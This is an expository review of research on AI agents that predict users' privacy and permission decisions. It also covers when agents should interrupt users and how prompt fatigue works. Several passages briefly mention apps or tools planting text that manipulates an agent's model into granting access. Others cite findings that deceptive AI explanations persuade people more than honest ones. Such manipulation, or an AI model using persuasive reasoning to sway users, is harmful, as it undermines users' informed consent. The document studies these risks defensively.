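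Some participants noticed the excessive requests. The share of participants who chose "never share" at least once was 68% for questions with only necessary data and 78.8% for questions that included unnecessary data. This increase is notable because far fewer questions included unnecessary data, so participants had fewer chances to refuse.

### Filling in missing answers

The assistant combines two methods. One is collaborative filtering, which shopping and film sites use for recommendations. It predicts a person's choices from those of people who have made similar choices before. If two people have answered most requests the same way, and one has refused to give a tax tool her social security number, the method would predict that the other will refuse too.

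Wu and colleagues arrange the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each type of data in a particular context. Most cells are empty, because nobody answers every question. To fill them, a model called LightGCN represents every person and every request as a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages each list with those of its neighbours, where a person's neighbours are the requests she has answered and a request's neighbours are the people who have answered it. The score for person *u* and request *r* is the dot product of their lists:

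*s*(*u*, *r*) = *u*₁*r*₁ + *u*₂*r*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*r*ₙ

The model predicts a grant if the score is above a threshold. Wu and colleagues set this threshold so that the rates of false grants and false denials were equal. The model cannot make a prediction for a request that nobody has answered.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, fills that gap. It receives the user's age range, education and gender, what she has said about her use of AI and her concern for privacy, and her past decisions, each with the task, the tool and the type of data. It then predicts her next decision, with a level of confidence. This method is called in-context learning because the model is given examples in its instructions instead of being retrained. It allows the assistant to predict decisions about types of data that were not in the examples.

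The combined version adds collaborative filtering's predictions to the language model's instructions as further examples. One example might be that when this user asks for last year's tax details, the recommended decision is to deny access to her social security number. Wu and colleagues include only high-confidence predictions, which cover 35% of requests. Including the rest made the assistant less accurate.

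### What 85.1% accuracy means

Wu and colleagues tested the assistant only on "always share" and "never share" answers, from the 181 participants who had given such answers in at least five scenarios. That left 7,563 decisions, with 5,244 grants and 2,319 denials. They hid a fifth of the questions, let the assistant learn from the rest, and tested it on the hidden ones. They repeated this until they had tested every question once.

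The combined assistant matched 85.1% of the decisions, compared with 84.4% for the language model alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone. But a rule that allowed everything would have matched 69.3% (5,244 of 7,563 decisions).

The improvement over that rule is clearest in the false grants. The assistant granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to deny and denied 14.8% of those they wanted to grant. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests with the same mix of answers, so that its user would grant 693 and deny 307:

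| Policy | Decided without the user | Passed to the user | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 1,000 | 0 | 307, all false grants |
| Combined assistant decides everything | 1,000 | 0 | About 150 (47 false grants and 103 false denials) |
| Combined assistant, high confidence only | 259 | 741 | About 15 |
| Collaborative filtering, high confidence only | 273 | 727 | About 11 |

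Compared with allowing everything, the assistant prevents 260 false grants but adds 103 false denials. This is an improvement unless false grants matter much less than false denials. But an agent that refused everything would make no false grants and 693 false denials, so it would do better than the assistant if a false grant is more than about 13 times as bad as a false denial. A leaked social security number could easily be that much worse than a delayed tax form.

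The last two rows show the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. If the assistant acts only when its confidence is at least 0.91, its accuracy rises to 94.4%, but its coverage falls to 25.9%. If an agent makes *n* requests and the assistant has coverage *c* and accuracy *a* on the requests it decides, the user gets *n*(1 − *c*) prompts and the assistant makes *nc*(1 − *a*) mistakes. Raising the threshold reduces the mistakes but adds prompts. At the 0.91 threshold, the user still has to answer almost three quarters of the requests, so there is far less automation than Wu and colleagues want.

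At its own strict threshold, collaborative filtering alone was slightly better on both measures, with 95.8% accuracy at 27.3% coverage, so the main advantage of adding the language model is that it can handle new types of data. The language model's confidence score is also only its own estimate. Wu and colleagues cite research that found such scores reliable, but the model will still make at least some mistakes with high confidence, as the phone classifiers did.

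### The answers left out of the test

The test excludes "ask me next time" answers, which were the most common kind. Participants answered "always share" to about 33.8% of requests and "never share" to about 10.7%, and asked to decide again next time for the remaining 55.5%.

The assistant can't predict that third wish, because it learned only from "always" and "never". It asks the user when it can't confidently predict whether she would say yes or no, but she may be certain to say yes and still want to be asked. For example, a traveller might approve every request for her passport scan but want to see each one first. An assistant trained only on yes and no could correctly predict her yes and share the scan without telling her, which would count as a success.

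*Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) scores the same data differently, counting only "always share" as permission. It treats the other three answers as refusing automatic sharing, though not necessarily all sharing. This suits an assistant that acts without asking, because a user who wanted to be asked did not authorize it to do so.

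The model also accounts for permissions that depend on others. For example, placing an order depends on access to a credit card. The model estimates the probability *q* that a user would grant a permission if she had already granted the ones it depends on, then multiplies *q* by the probabilities that she would grant those. If a user has a 60% chance of allowing access to her card, and a 50% chance of allowing orders once she has allowed that access, the model gives orders a 30% chance. It therefore never rates the order as more likely than the card access it requires.

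Cui and colleagues trained the model on 150 of Wu and colleagues' participants, plus 500 imaginary ones that ChatGPT generated, and tested it on 51 other participants. The model had information about these 51 people's background and attitudes but none of their past decisions. Its AUC was about 0.68, meaning it scored a randomly chosen "always share" request higher than a randomly chosen other request about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of actual grants it found with the share of its predicted grants that were right, was 0.41. If a third of the answers are "always share", a rule that shares everything scores about 0.5, but it also overrides everyone who gave a different answer.

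### Starting without a history

Without past decisions, Wu and colleagues' own assistant had only a person's background and attitudes to go on, and it was 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than allowing everything. In the example of 1,000 requests, allowing everything would make 307 false grants. The assistant would make 94, but it would also make 238 false denials.

Accuracy rose to 77.7% when the assistant could see decisions from one to four tasks, and to 82.1% with two to eight. Wu and colleagues emphasise how quickly accuracy improved. But a task often involves several types of data, so a user may have to answer a dozen or more prompts across four tasks.

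*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) found an even weaker link between people's traits and their decisions. It tested how well nine language models could predict real people's answers to questions in five published studies, including Wu and colleagues'. The models were given no past decisions and had to choose among all the possible answers. For 200 of Wu and colleagues' participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct answer out of four 42.7% of the time when given their experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. Always predicting the most common answer to each question was right 54.0% of the time.

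The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini, because the count of the most common answers included the people being predicted. Still, it suggests that knowing what most people say about a request is more useful than knowing these facts about one person. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference across the five studies.

People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models tend to predict that such people will share freely. That prediction has some basis, since participants in Wu and colleagues' study who knew AI tools better chose "always share" more often. But an individual may not follow the group's tendency, and an experienced user who guards her data would start with an assistant that shares too much.

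### People whose answers depend on the domain

The assistant's accuracy also varied widely between users. It was more than 90% accurate for 35.4% of participants and perfect for 12.7%. Its average accuracy was 69.7% for the fifth of participants for whom it did worst and 97.6% for the fifth for whom it did best.

Much of the difference seems to come from how consistent people were. Wu and colleagues calculated the share of requests each person granted in each domain and the standard deviation of those shares, which is zero for someone who grants the same share in every domain. The assistant was 98.0% accurate for a participant with a standard deviation of 0.01 and 49.0% for one with 0.43.

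The second participant usually shared data for smart home, travel and health tasks but refused for social, finance and shopping tasks. Suppose the assistant is predicting this person's finance decisions from examples that come mostly from travel and health. Nearly all of those examples are grants, so it predicts another grant. If the examples come mostly from shopping, it predicts refusals in travel too. In both cases it has learned how willing the person is to share data on average, but that willingness depends on the domain.

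More examples from each domain would help. The participants whose decisions the assistant predicted most accurately had histories covering 11.7 tasks on average, compared with 9.4 for those it predicted least accurately. Consistent answers within a domain don't guarantee accurate predictions. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or denied everything in smart home tasks, yet that domain had the lowest accuracy, 80.1%. The study used only one smart home tool, so the assistant may often have had to predict these answers from decisions in other domains.

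Data from similar users is also less helpful for people with unusual preferences. Collaborative filtering's recommendations were 99.5% accurate for the participants with the highest overall accuracy and 89.5% accurate for those with the lowest. The language model tended to follow these recommendations even when they were wrong.

The ten participants whose answers varied most within domains all rated privacy as very important. Several drew sensible distinctions, such as giving a finance tool their tax filing status but not their bank account number. The assistant will therefore probably be least reliable for some of the people who think hardest about each request. The phone classifiers had the same weakness and did well mainly for people who nearly always gave the same answer.

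Some of the consistency may also come from the survey itself. Participants in the test each gave about 42 "always" or "never" answers, along with other answers, in about 18 minutes. At that speed, they may have clicked the same answer several times in a row. A single session also cannot show whether they would give the same answers a month later, or with their real data at stake.

### Learning people's mistakes

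Wu and colleagues score the assistant as correct when it matches the participant's answer, whether or not the task needed the data. Even a perfectly accurate assistant would therefore share too much if its user does. For example, a user who always gives out the name of her workspace teaches the assistant to do the same.

Collaborative filtering can spread the habit to other people. If nine users with similar records have agreed to share their workspace name, the method will probably predict that a tenth would share hers, even if each of the nine made a small mistake in agreeing and she has never considered the question.

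The accuracy figures cannot show this problem. Wu and colleagues state that, after their first two analyses, they considered only the questions with correct data. If they also did so when testing the assistant, the test contained no requests for unnecessary data, and the 15.2% false grant rate does not show how the assistant would treat a tool that asks for too much. If the test did include such requests, copying a participant's oversharing counted as a correct answer.

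Answers from everyday use would probably be worse training data than the study's. Participants in the study had just thought about their privacy concerns, and every permission question came with a warning. A user in the middle of booking a flight has had neither the reflection nor the warning, and she may also be so used to permission requests that she pays them little attention. An assistant that keeps learning from such answers would predict them more accurately but wouldn't protect her any better.

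However, the assistant was often stricter with sensitive data than people wanted. It wrongly denied 87.5% of the requests for payment details that participants would have granted, and 66.7% of those for a driving licence number. If a user relied on it to book flights, the agent would often be unable to pay.

One remedy is to check separately whether the user would allow the data to be shared and whether the task requires it, and to share it automatically only if it passes both checks. The data minimisers described earlier could do the second check. The assistant could then learn the user's preferences without learning her misunderstandings about what tools need, although minimisers make mistakes too.

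### Keeping the user involved

Wu and colleagues call their assistant a proof of concept and propose limits on its use. It should decide only when its confidence is high and pass other requests to the user. The confidence threshold could vary by user and domain, so that someone worried about her finances would get more questions about them. The assistant could also avoid making decisions about the types of data on which people disagree most, such as account passwords and employment details. The agent's language model should have no direct access to the assistant, because malicious text from a tool could manipulate that model.

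Wu and colleagues also want users to be able to make explicit decisions, withdraw permissions and correct the assistant, since people's circumstances change and they may stop trusting a company. Michael and Roesner found that few research systems offer such controls. Wu and colleagues did not build or test them either, so it is unknown whether users would notice the assistant's mistakes.

Some later designs make it easier to see why an assistant reached a decision. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, criticise simply showing a language model a list of past decisions, because the model's reasoning is unreliable and users cannot check it. Their system, ARIEL, reuses a past decision only if it logically implies the new one. If a user let a bank have her full social security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the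 same bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. A language model ranks types of data by sensitivity and places each request in the ranking, and a fixed rule then compares the two requests. If no past decision implies an answer, ARIEL asks the user.

In tests on data about smart home assistants and education, ARIEL achieved up to 40.6% lower F1 error on requests that users would approve than a language model that was only given past decisions. It can also identify the past decision behind each new one. But it relies on a language model to rank the data correctly, and it doesn't distinguish careless approvals from considered ones when it reuses them.

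In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to condense a person's past answers into a short description of how she thinks about privacy. Their system, NARRIVA, tests the description against her known answers and revises it until it predicts them consistently. It predicted answers to new questions with up to 87% accuracy in one of five survey datasets, and improved on a model given no personal information by 6 to 17 percentage points. A user could read such a description and object to it, which she cannot do with LightGCN's lists of numbers.

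Fawaz and colleagues also found that predictions were worse for people whose decisions were inconsistent. They suggest that an agent should detect inconsistencies, show them to the person and ask a targeted question. For the participant who shared data for travel but not for shopping, asking once whether the kind of task matters might be more useful than requesting another ten individual approvals.

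Withdrawing an answer is harder when an assistant also learns from other people. If a user deletes an old "always share" answer, she leaves an empty cell in the table, and collaborative filtering may fill it with another yes because people like her said yes. To be sure the assistant stops sharing the data, she would need a way to record a refusal that no prediction can override.

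## A language model that applies a written privacy statement

A user could tell an assistant in her own words what she wants, instead of training it by answering dozens of prompts. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) tested this on phone permissions. Each participant wrote a short privacy statement, and a language model applied it to permission requests. The model needed no record of past answers, and it could weigh the statement against other considerations rather than enforce it exactly as written.

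### Statements and requests

The researchers recruited people in Britain and the United States through Prolific and kept 307 of the 393 who finished. Participants wrote their privacy statements by answering four questions, which typically took about eight minutes. The questions covered how comfortable they were sharing personal information, how they traded privacy against convenience, what they considered sensitive and whom they trusted. A statement could be as broad as "I am very concerned about my privacy" or as narrow as "I share location only for the purpose of navigation".

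The requests came from 14 popular Android apps and covered six permissions, such as contacts and location. For 84 of them, participants saw only the app and the permission. Another 27 came with screenshots and a description of what the user was doing, and two of the researchers sorted these into three types:

| Type | Definition | Example | Number | Expected answer | Participants who denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
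| Essential | The user has started something that is impossible without the access | She presses the camera button for a WhatsApp video call | 6 | Allow | 8% |
| Sensitive | The access has no apparent benefit, or is unrelated to what she is doing or to the app's purpose | Instagram requests the camera after she likes a post | 6 | Deny | 55% |
| Discretionary | Everything else | Uber requests her calendar to suggest rides to her appointments | 15 | None | 54% |

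Participants made 14,682 decisions to allow or deny, not counting answers such as "not sure". OpenAI's GPT-4o decided the same requests using each participant's written privacy statement. Each participant then saw up to eight of the model's decisions with its reasons, and said whether they agreed and why. This produced feedback on 1,298 of the model's decisions about requests that participants had already decided themselves.

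### One request, from statement to decision

One of the sensitive requests came from Airbnb. The user is planning a trip in three months' time and presses "Start your search", and the app asks for her location. The system would handle this as follows:

1. During setup, she has written that she shares her location only for navigation.
2. When the request arrives, the phone collects the app's name, the permission and a description of what she is doing, including the text on her screen.
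3. The model receives all this with her statement and some fixed instructions. They tell it to consider the app's purpose, the developer's trustworthiness, the risks and whether the feature would work without the access. If unsure, it should "err on the side of caution".
4. The model returns a decision (allow, allow once or deny) and a short reason. It might deny this request because a search for a future trip needs a destination, not her current position.
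5. The system measures confidence by the probability that the model assigned to the word "deny" as it wrote it. If that was 95% and the phone's threshold is 90%, the phone blocks the request. Below the threshold, it asks her.

Groschupp and colleagues tested the decisions on descriptions of requests, not on working phones. They also assumed that apps would not try to manipulate the model, for example by displaying text that tells it to grant access.

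For the Airbnb request, the choice of model affected the outcome more than what participants had written. About 71% of participants allowed the request, but GPT-4o, applying their own statements, denied it for 88% of them. Mistral Medium 3, given the same instructions and statements, denied it for only 11%.

### Matching the majority and matching a person

The researchers first tested six models without any statements. GPT-4.1 did best, choosing the same answer as the majority of participants on 86% of the requests, and the others did so on 75% to 85%. Every model allowed all six essential requests. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also denied all six sensitive ones. The majority of participants denied only four of those, and two of the models denied only three.

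Individuals' decisions were harder to match. GPT-4o matched 66% of participants' decisions without a statement and 70% with one. Denying everything would have matched 56%. For one participant, a model working without a statement matched 27% of decisions. With statements, agreement reached 100% for some participants, but the lowest score fell to 17%. The largest individual gain was 55 percentage points, and the largest loss was 33.

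Those who gained most had usually written something emphatic and then acted on it, like the participant who wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs." Those who lost had often contradicted themselves by describing broad approval and then refusing a lot, or the reverse. Others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions. Longer statements helped slightly (the correlation between length and agreement was 0.18). Asking specifically about phones made no significant difference, so one general statement might also work for AI agents.

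Very privacy-conscious people benefited more than most. Flemings and Annavaram found something similar when they gave models people's attitudes and experience with AI. The models otherwise defaulted to an average user. The added information raised their accuracy from 34% to 42% for people with strong privacy concerns and moderate experience, the largest gain of any group.

A model may also disregard a clear statement. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* tested written policies, such as one that allowed an assistant to disclose only the user's name. When a policy required withholding data that suited the task, adding the policy did not change the behaviour of two small models in many cases: 51% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74% for Gemma3-4B. Larger models may do better, but a user who writes a policy could easily assume that it is working.

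### When agreement makes people less safe

Participants allowed 45% of the sensitive requests, so a model that safely denied them all would match their answers only 55% of the time. Personalisation therefore conflicts with safety when people grant more access than is safe.

This happened with Mistral. Without statements, the only sensitive request it allowed was Airbnb's, which accounted for 15% of the decisions in that category. With statements, it allowed 24%. GPT-4o's share fell from 17% to 13%, so a statement doesn't always make a model more permissive. Both models remained much stricter than the participants. Across all requests, statements reduced the share of decisions in which the model allowed what the participant had denied, from 16% to 10% for GPT-4o and from 10% to 6% for Mistral.

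Confidence thresholds can reduce false grants further, but the model may then grant almost nothing by itself. In one setting, GPT-4o could allow a request only at 100% confidence but could deny one at 50%. It decided 64.3% of requests and allowed none that participants had denied. Its error rates imply that it denied about 64% of requests even without thresholds, so nearly all of its decisions in this setting must have been denials. In 29.4% of the decisions it made, it denied a request the participant had allowed.

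High confidence may not be good evidence of a particular user's preferences either. Without privacy statements, GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more participants agreed with its answer (the correlation was 0.51). It could therefore be most confident about a user with unusual preferences in the cases where she differs from everyone else.

### Four standards for a correct decision

Whether these refusals were mistakes depends on the standard. The table shows how GPT-4o, using participants' statements, scored on the sensitive requests:

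| Standard | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | What the participant chose before seeing the model's decision | 55% |
| Considered answer | What she accepts after seeing the decision and its reasons | 79% (estimate) |
| Stated principle | What follows from her written statement | Not measured |
| Expert baseline | What the researchers' definitions require | 87% |

The first answer has the advantage that no model has influenced it, though the design of the prompt can. In experiments with cookie notices, *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) found that people were much more likely to refuse when "Do Not Agree" was already selected or when "Agree" was harder to reach. First answers in a study can also differ from the ones people give on their own devices. Some of Groschupp and colleagues' participants reported which permissions they had granted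 on their own phones, and they allowed only 77% of those permissions in the study.

A user can write down her privacy principles when she has time to think and isn't trying to finish a task, and she can reread and change them later. But a short statement leaves gaps. "Only for navigation" does not settle whether a taxi app may use her location to send a driver. People also depart from their principles. Flemings and Annavaram found that stated attitudes alone often predicted decisions less well than experience with AI did. This doesn't show whether statements or decisions are the better guide to what someone wants. A person who writes that she protects her friends' details, then gives Duolingo her contacts for three free days of its paid version, may have been tempted, or may care less about those details than she likes to think.

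The expert baseline offers the most protection, but it covers only 12 of the 111 requests and depends on the judgement of two researchers. One request they classed as sensitive came from WhatsApp, which asked to look through the user's photos and delete blurry ones when her storage is full. Some people would find that useful, and 38% of participants allowed it. The definition of "essential" is also flawed. It covered a location request that Tinder, a dating app, makes before setup can continue. Tinder has a good reason to know where its users are, but any developer could make a request essential in this sense by refusing to let people continue without it.

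Discretionary requests have no baseline, so the user's privacy statement is probably the best guide. Where a baseline exists and the statement allows something it forbids, asking the user is better than silently following either one. Following the statement may expose data she cannot get back, and following the baseline overrides a decision she thought she had made.

### Reflection or persuasion

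The considered answer is in principle the most attractive of the four standards, because it is the user's own judgement with better information. Groschupp and colleagues collected feedback on 611 decisions where the participant and GPT-4o had disagreed about whether to grant access. After reading the model's reasons, participants sided with it in 49% of these cases, kept their own view in 42% and were unsure in the rest. They accepted about 60% of the model's decisions that were stricter than their own, but only 27% of those that were more permissive.

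This difference suggests that participants did not simply accept whatever they read. They may have noticed a risk they had missed, and some said that the model had considered technical details. But agreeing with the cautious option may also feel more responsible. Participants reported whether they agreed with the model and why, but the survey did not test whether they would have changed their minds without reading anything. Help Net Security's *AI vs. you*, an account of the study's first version, points out that some participants came to support unsafe decisions after reading the model's explanation.

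People can also give reasons for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then justify their choice. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected text. The comparison is loose because Groschupp and colleagues' participants knew which decisions came from the model, but Wu's result still makes agreement after the fact weaker evidence that people thought a decision through.

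Other experiments have compared AI advice with and without explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted things such as whether a student would pass a course. Written explanations made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised agreement with correct advice from 70% to 75%, but people got no better at rejecting incorrect advice.

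*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a model's explanations clearly helped people judge its answers to logic questions from the American law school admission test. With the explanations, people agreed with 89% of its correct answers, up from 63%, and recovered from 48% of its wrong ones, up from 28%. This may be because a logic question contains everything the reader needs to check the argument. Some reasons for a permission decision are just as easy to check. A user can test the model's claim that Airbnb can search without her location by typing in a city, but she has no such test for its claim that a developer is trustworthy.

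An experiment could separate reflection from persuasion by varying what people see after their first answer. One group would answer again with no new information, which would show how often people change their minds anyway. A second would see only the model's decision, and a third would also see its reasons. A fourth would see the opposite decision with equally fluent reasons. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) used a related design and had 1,192 people rate news headlines before and after an AI judged the headlines true or false. The AI's deceptive explanations were more convincing than its honest ones.

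For essential and sensitive requests, reflection should move people towards the baseline much more often than away from it, while persuasion would move them almost as easily in either direction. Discretionary requests have no baseline, so researchers would need other ways to tell reflection from persuasion. They could ask the same people again a month later, without showing them the model's reasons, or check whether those people applied their new view to a different app. They could also give some participants the relevant facts without any recommendation.

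Groschupp and colleagues estimate the model's success rate at between 79% and 99%, depending on the type of request and the standard. The 79% figure is for sensitive requests and counts every disagreement that participants resolved in the model's favour as a success. It would fall to 67% if persuasion caused half of those reversals.

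## When a question is worth the interruption

Most of the systems described so far ask the user when they are unsure what she would answer, but uncertainty alone is a poor reason to interrupt her. An agent should also consider how much harm a mistake would do and whether she would notice it if asked. It may do better to pick between two folder names even if it has no idea which she prefers, and to check before clearing a database even if it is 99.9% sure she wants that.

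### The cost of asking and of not asking

Let *p* be the chance that the user does not want an action, and *L* the loss if the agent takes it anyway. Let *c* be the loss of time and concentration from asking her, and *d* the chance that she catches an unwanted action when a prompt shows it to her.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, she pays *c* every time, and the unwanted actions she misses still cost *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. Asking is the cheaper choice when *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to

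*pdL* > *c*

Suppose a coding agent wants to run a command that has one chance in 1,000 of destroying data its user needs, which would cost $5,000 to replace. Reading the permission prompt takes her about a minute, worth 50 cents at $30 an hour.

| Chance that she catches it (*d*) | Loss avoided by asking (*pdL*) | Cost of asking (*c*) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
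| 13.6% | $0.68 | $0.50 | $0.18 |
| 5% | $0.25 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |

The two lower rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The break-even rate in the example is 10%, so the same prompt would be worth showing early in a session but would waste time later.

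The rule leaves out false denials. If the user mistakenly refuses 1% of the actions she wants, and each refusal costs her $10, every prompt costs another 10 cents. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the gain from asking falls from 18 cents to 8.

Rearranged as *p* > *c*/(*dL*), the rule gives how much doubt an agent should have before it asks. With a catch rate of 13.6%, it should ask about a possible $5,000 loss if the chance that the action is unwanted is above 0.074%. For a $50 loss, the threshold is 7.4%. Using a single confidence threshold for every request, as the phone classifiers do, therefore produces too many questions about small losses and too few about large ones.

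### Acting, asking or holding back

An agent can act, ask, or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) compares these options by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read each email a user opened and estimated the chance that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

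Let *q* be the chance that the user wants the action, and suppose the outcomes have these values:

| Option | If she wants the action | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The figures for asking include a 0.1 penalty for the question and a 90% chance that she catches an unwanted action. The expected value of acting is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0, and the values of asking and doing nothing are calculated the same way. Doing nothing is best when *q* is below 29%, asking is best between 29% and 89%, and acting is best above 89%.

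If her catch rate falls to 13.6%, asking about an unwanted action is worth only about 0.04, and asking is never the best choice, whatever the value of *q*. The agent should then act if *q* is above 62.5% and otherwise do nothing. So if a user has stopped reading prompts, the agent should go ahead with only some of the actions it used to ask about, and drop the others or find a safer way to do them.

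The thresholds also shift with the user's situation. An unwanted action is more annoying when she is concentrating on something else, so the agent should be surer before acting. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold for acting falls. LookOut's users could set the values or the two thresholds themselves. The system could also learn how long to wait before offering help, because people took longer to read longer emails.

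LookOut's worst mistake was putting an unneeded appointment on the screen, so a careless answer did little harm. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agents built on language models. Its agent estimates what the user might want, simulates possible answers to a question, and calculates how much those answers would improve its final choice on average. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

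But these were clarifying questions, such as what size of T-shirt the user wants, which she can't answer without some thought. She can answer a permission prompt by tapping "Allow" without reading it, so the calculation for permissions has to include the chance that she will.

### How prompts wear out attention

Each prompt also affects how people respond to later ones. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week field experiment in which people heeded permission warnings much less over time. The decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

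Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what this costs. The catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, or about 0.24 percentage points per prompt. Suppose 50 more prompts will follow, each guarding against an expected loss of $5. One extra prompt now would then cost 0.0024 × $5 × 50, or 60 cents, in later mistakes that the user fails to catch, on top of the 50 cents it costs her immediately. The prompt is therefore worth showing only if she would catch more than 22% of unwanted actions, a higher rate than the testers managed even when fresh. The estimate assumes that the decline is steady and that the prompts cause it, though ordinary tiredness may explain part of it.

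People may also pay less attention because there is rarely anything to find. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes research on visual search, in which people miss far more targets when targets are rare. The effect occurs even among trained radiologists and airport security staff. Permission prompts are a different task, but if the effect carries over, a low *p* lowers *d* as well. An agent that stopped asking about harmless actions would then help its user both by showing her fewer prompts and by raising the share that deserve a refusal. This fits Felt and colleagues' view that attention is a finite resource that all apps share.

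Even an attentive user can't catch a problem that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

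### Making mistakes cheaper

Designers can also reduce *L*. Suppose the user of the coding agent has a backup that works 95% of the time and takes $20 worth of effort to restore. The expected loss from a destructive command falls from $5,000 to 0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $5,000, or $269. If the chance of a mistake is one in 1,000, asking would save an average of about 27 cents even if she caught every error, which is less than the prompt's 50-cent cost.

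Letting an agent act without asking and repairing its mistakes later works only if the user notices the damage while she can still undo it. A backup that the system overwrites every night won't help someone who discovers a missing file a week later. Some mistakes can't be undone at all, such as sending a passport number to the wrong company, so a disclosure may justify a prompt when a much larger change to the user's own files does not.

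### Where to check within a long task

The rule so far treats each action separately, but an early mistake in a long task can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) therefore treat confirmation as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as travel planning. When the final result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, checked the steps until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check.

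In the resulting model, each step has some chance of being right, and once one step is wrong, all later ones are too. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time still needed, apart from the agent's first run through the steps, is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirmation time + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [time to diagnose, correct and redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

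The sum covers every step *m* between the two checks, and *V* is the time needed from a given point if all later checks are in the best places. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find those places.

Frequent checks save time only when the agent makes enough mistakes. Suppose a task has two steps left, and confirming the result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one minute. If each step has an 85% chance of being right, one check at the end takes 2.4 minutes on average, and checking after each step takes 3.1. If the chance is 50%, one check at the end takes 8.5 minutes and checking after each step takes 8.0. These figures exclude the time spent explaining the correction, which is the same under any schedule.

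Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer when the error came late.

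Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, which favours checking along the way. The simulated agents were also designed to get each step right only 87.5% to 93% of the time, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks. The comparison shows only that the schedule beats a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues compared it with other ways of placing checks in simulations, but not with participants.

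For permissions, the main limitation is that the model counts only time. It treats both a wrong item in a shopping cart and an email to the wrong person as delays, although no one can take back the email. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The model also assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check. But in Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials, though in three of those they could see that something had gone wrong.

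### A coding agent that learns when to ask

Both approaches need estimates of how likely the user is to object. *Hedwig*, a coding agent from Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), tries to learn this from the decisions of the developer using it, and adjusts how often it checks in. In a survey of 21 software engineers that guided the design, 11 wanted check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

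Hedwig uses ordinary code to enforce hard constraints, such as a ban on writing to the folder that configures the live product. It adds softer guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing functions, to the language model's instructions when it seems relevant. If a developer writes a rule in plain language, Hedwig shows her how it has classified the rule before storing it.

For actions that no hard constraint settles, Hedwig uses logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a score between 0 and 1. Its 13 features include the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar changes. After each decision she makes, the system adjusts the weights. In the example that Shukla and colleagues give, the score leads to one of three outcomes:

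| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | The action goes ahead and appears only in the summary at the end |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | The action goes ahead, and Hedwig flags it for later inspection |
| Below 0.20 | Hedwig asks the developer |

The middle option avoids interrupting the developer and still lets her know what happened, but it is safe only if she can undo the action. Hedwig does not yet use reversibility as a feature, so the score cannot distinguish a reversible edit from a permanent deletion.

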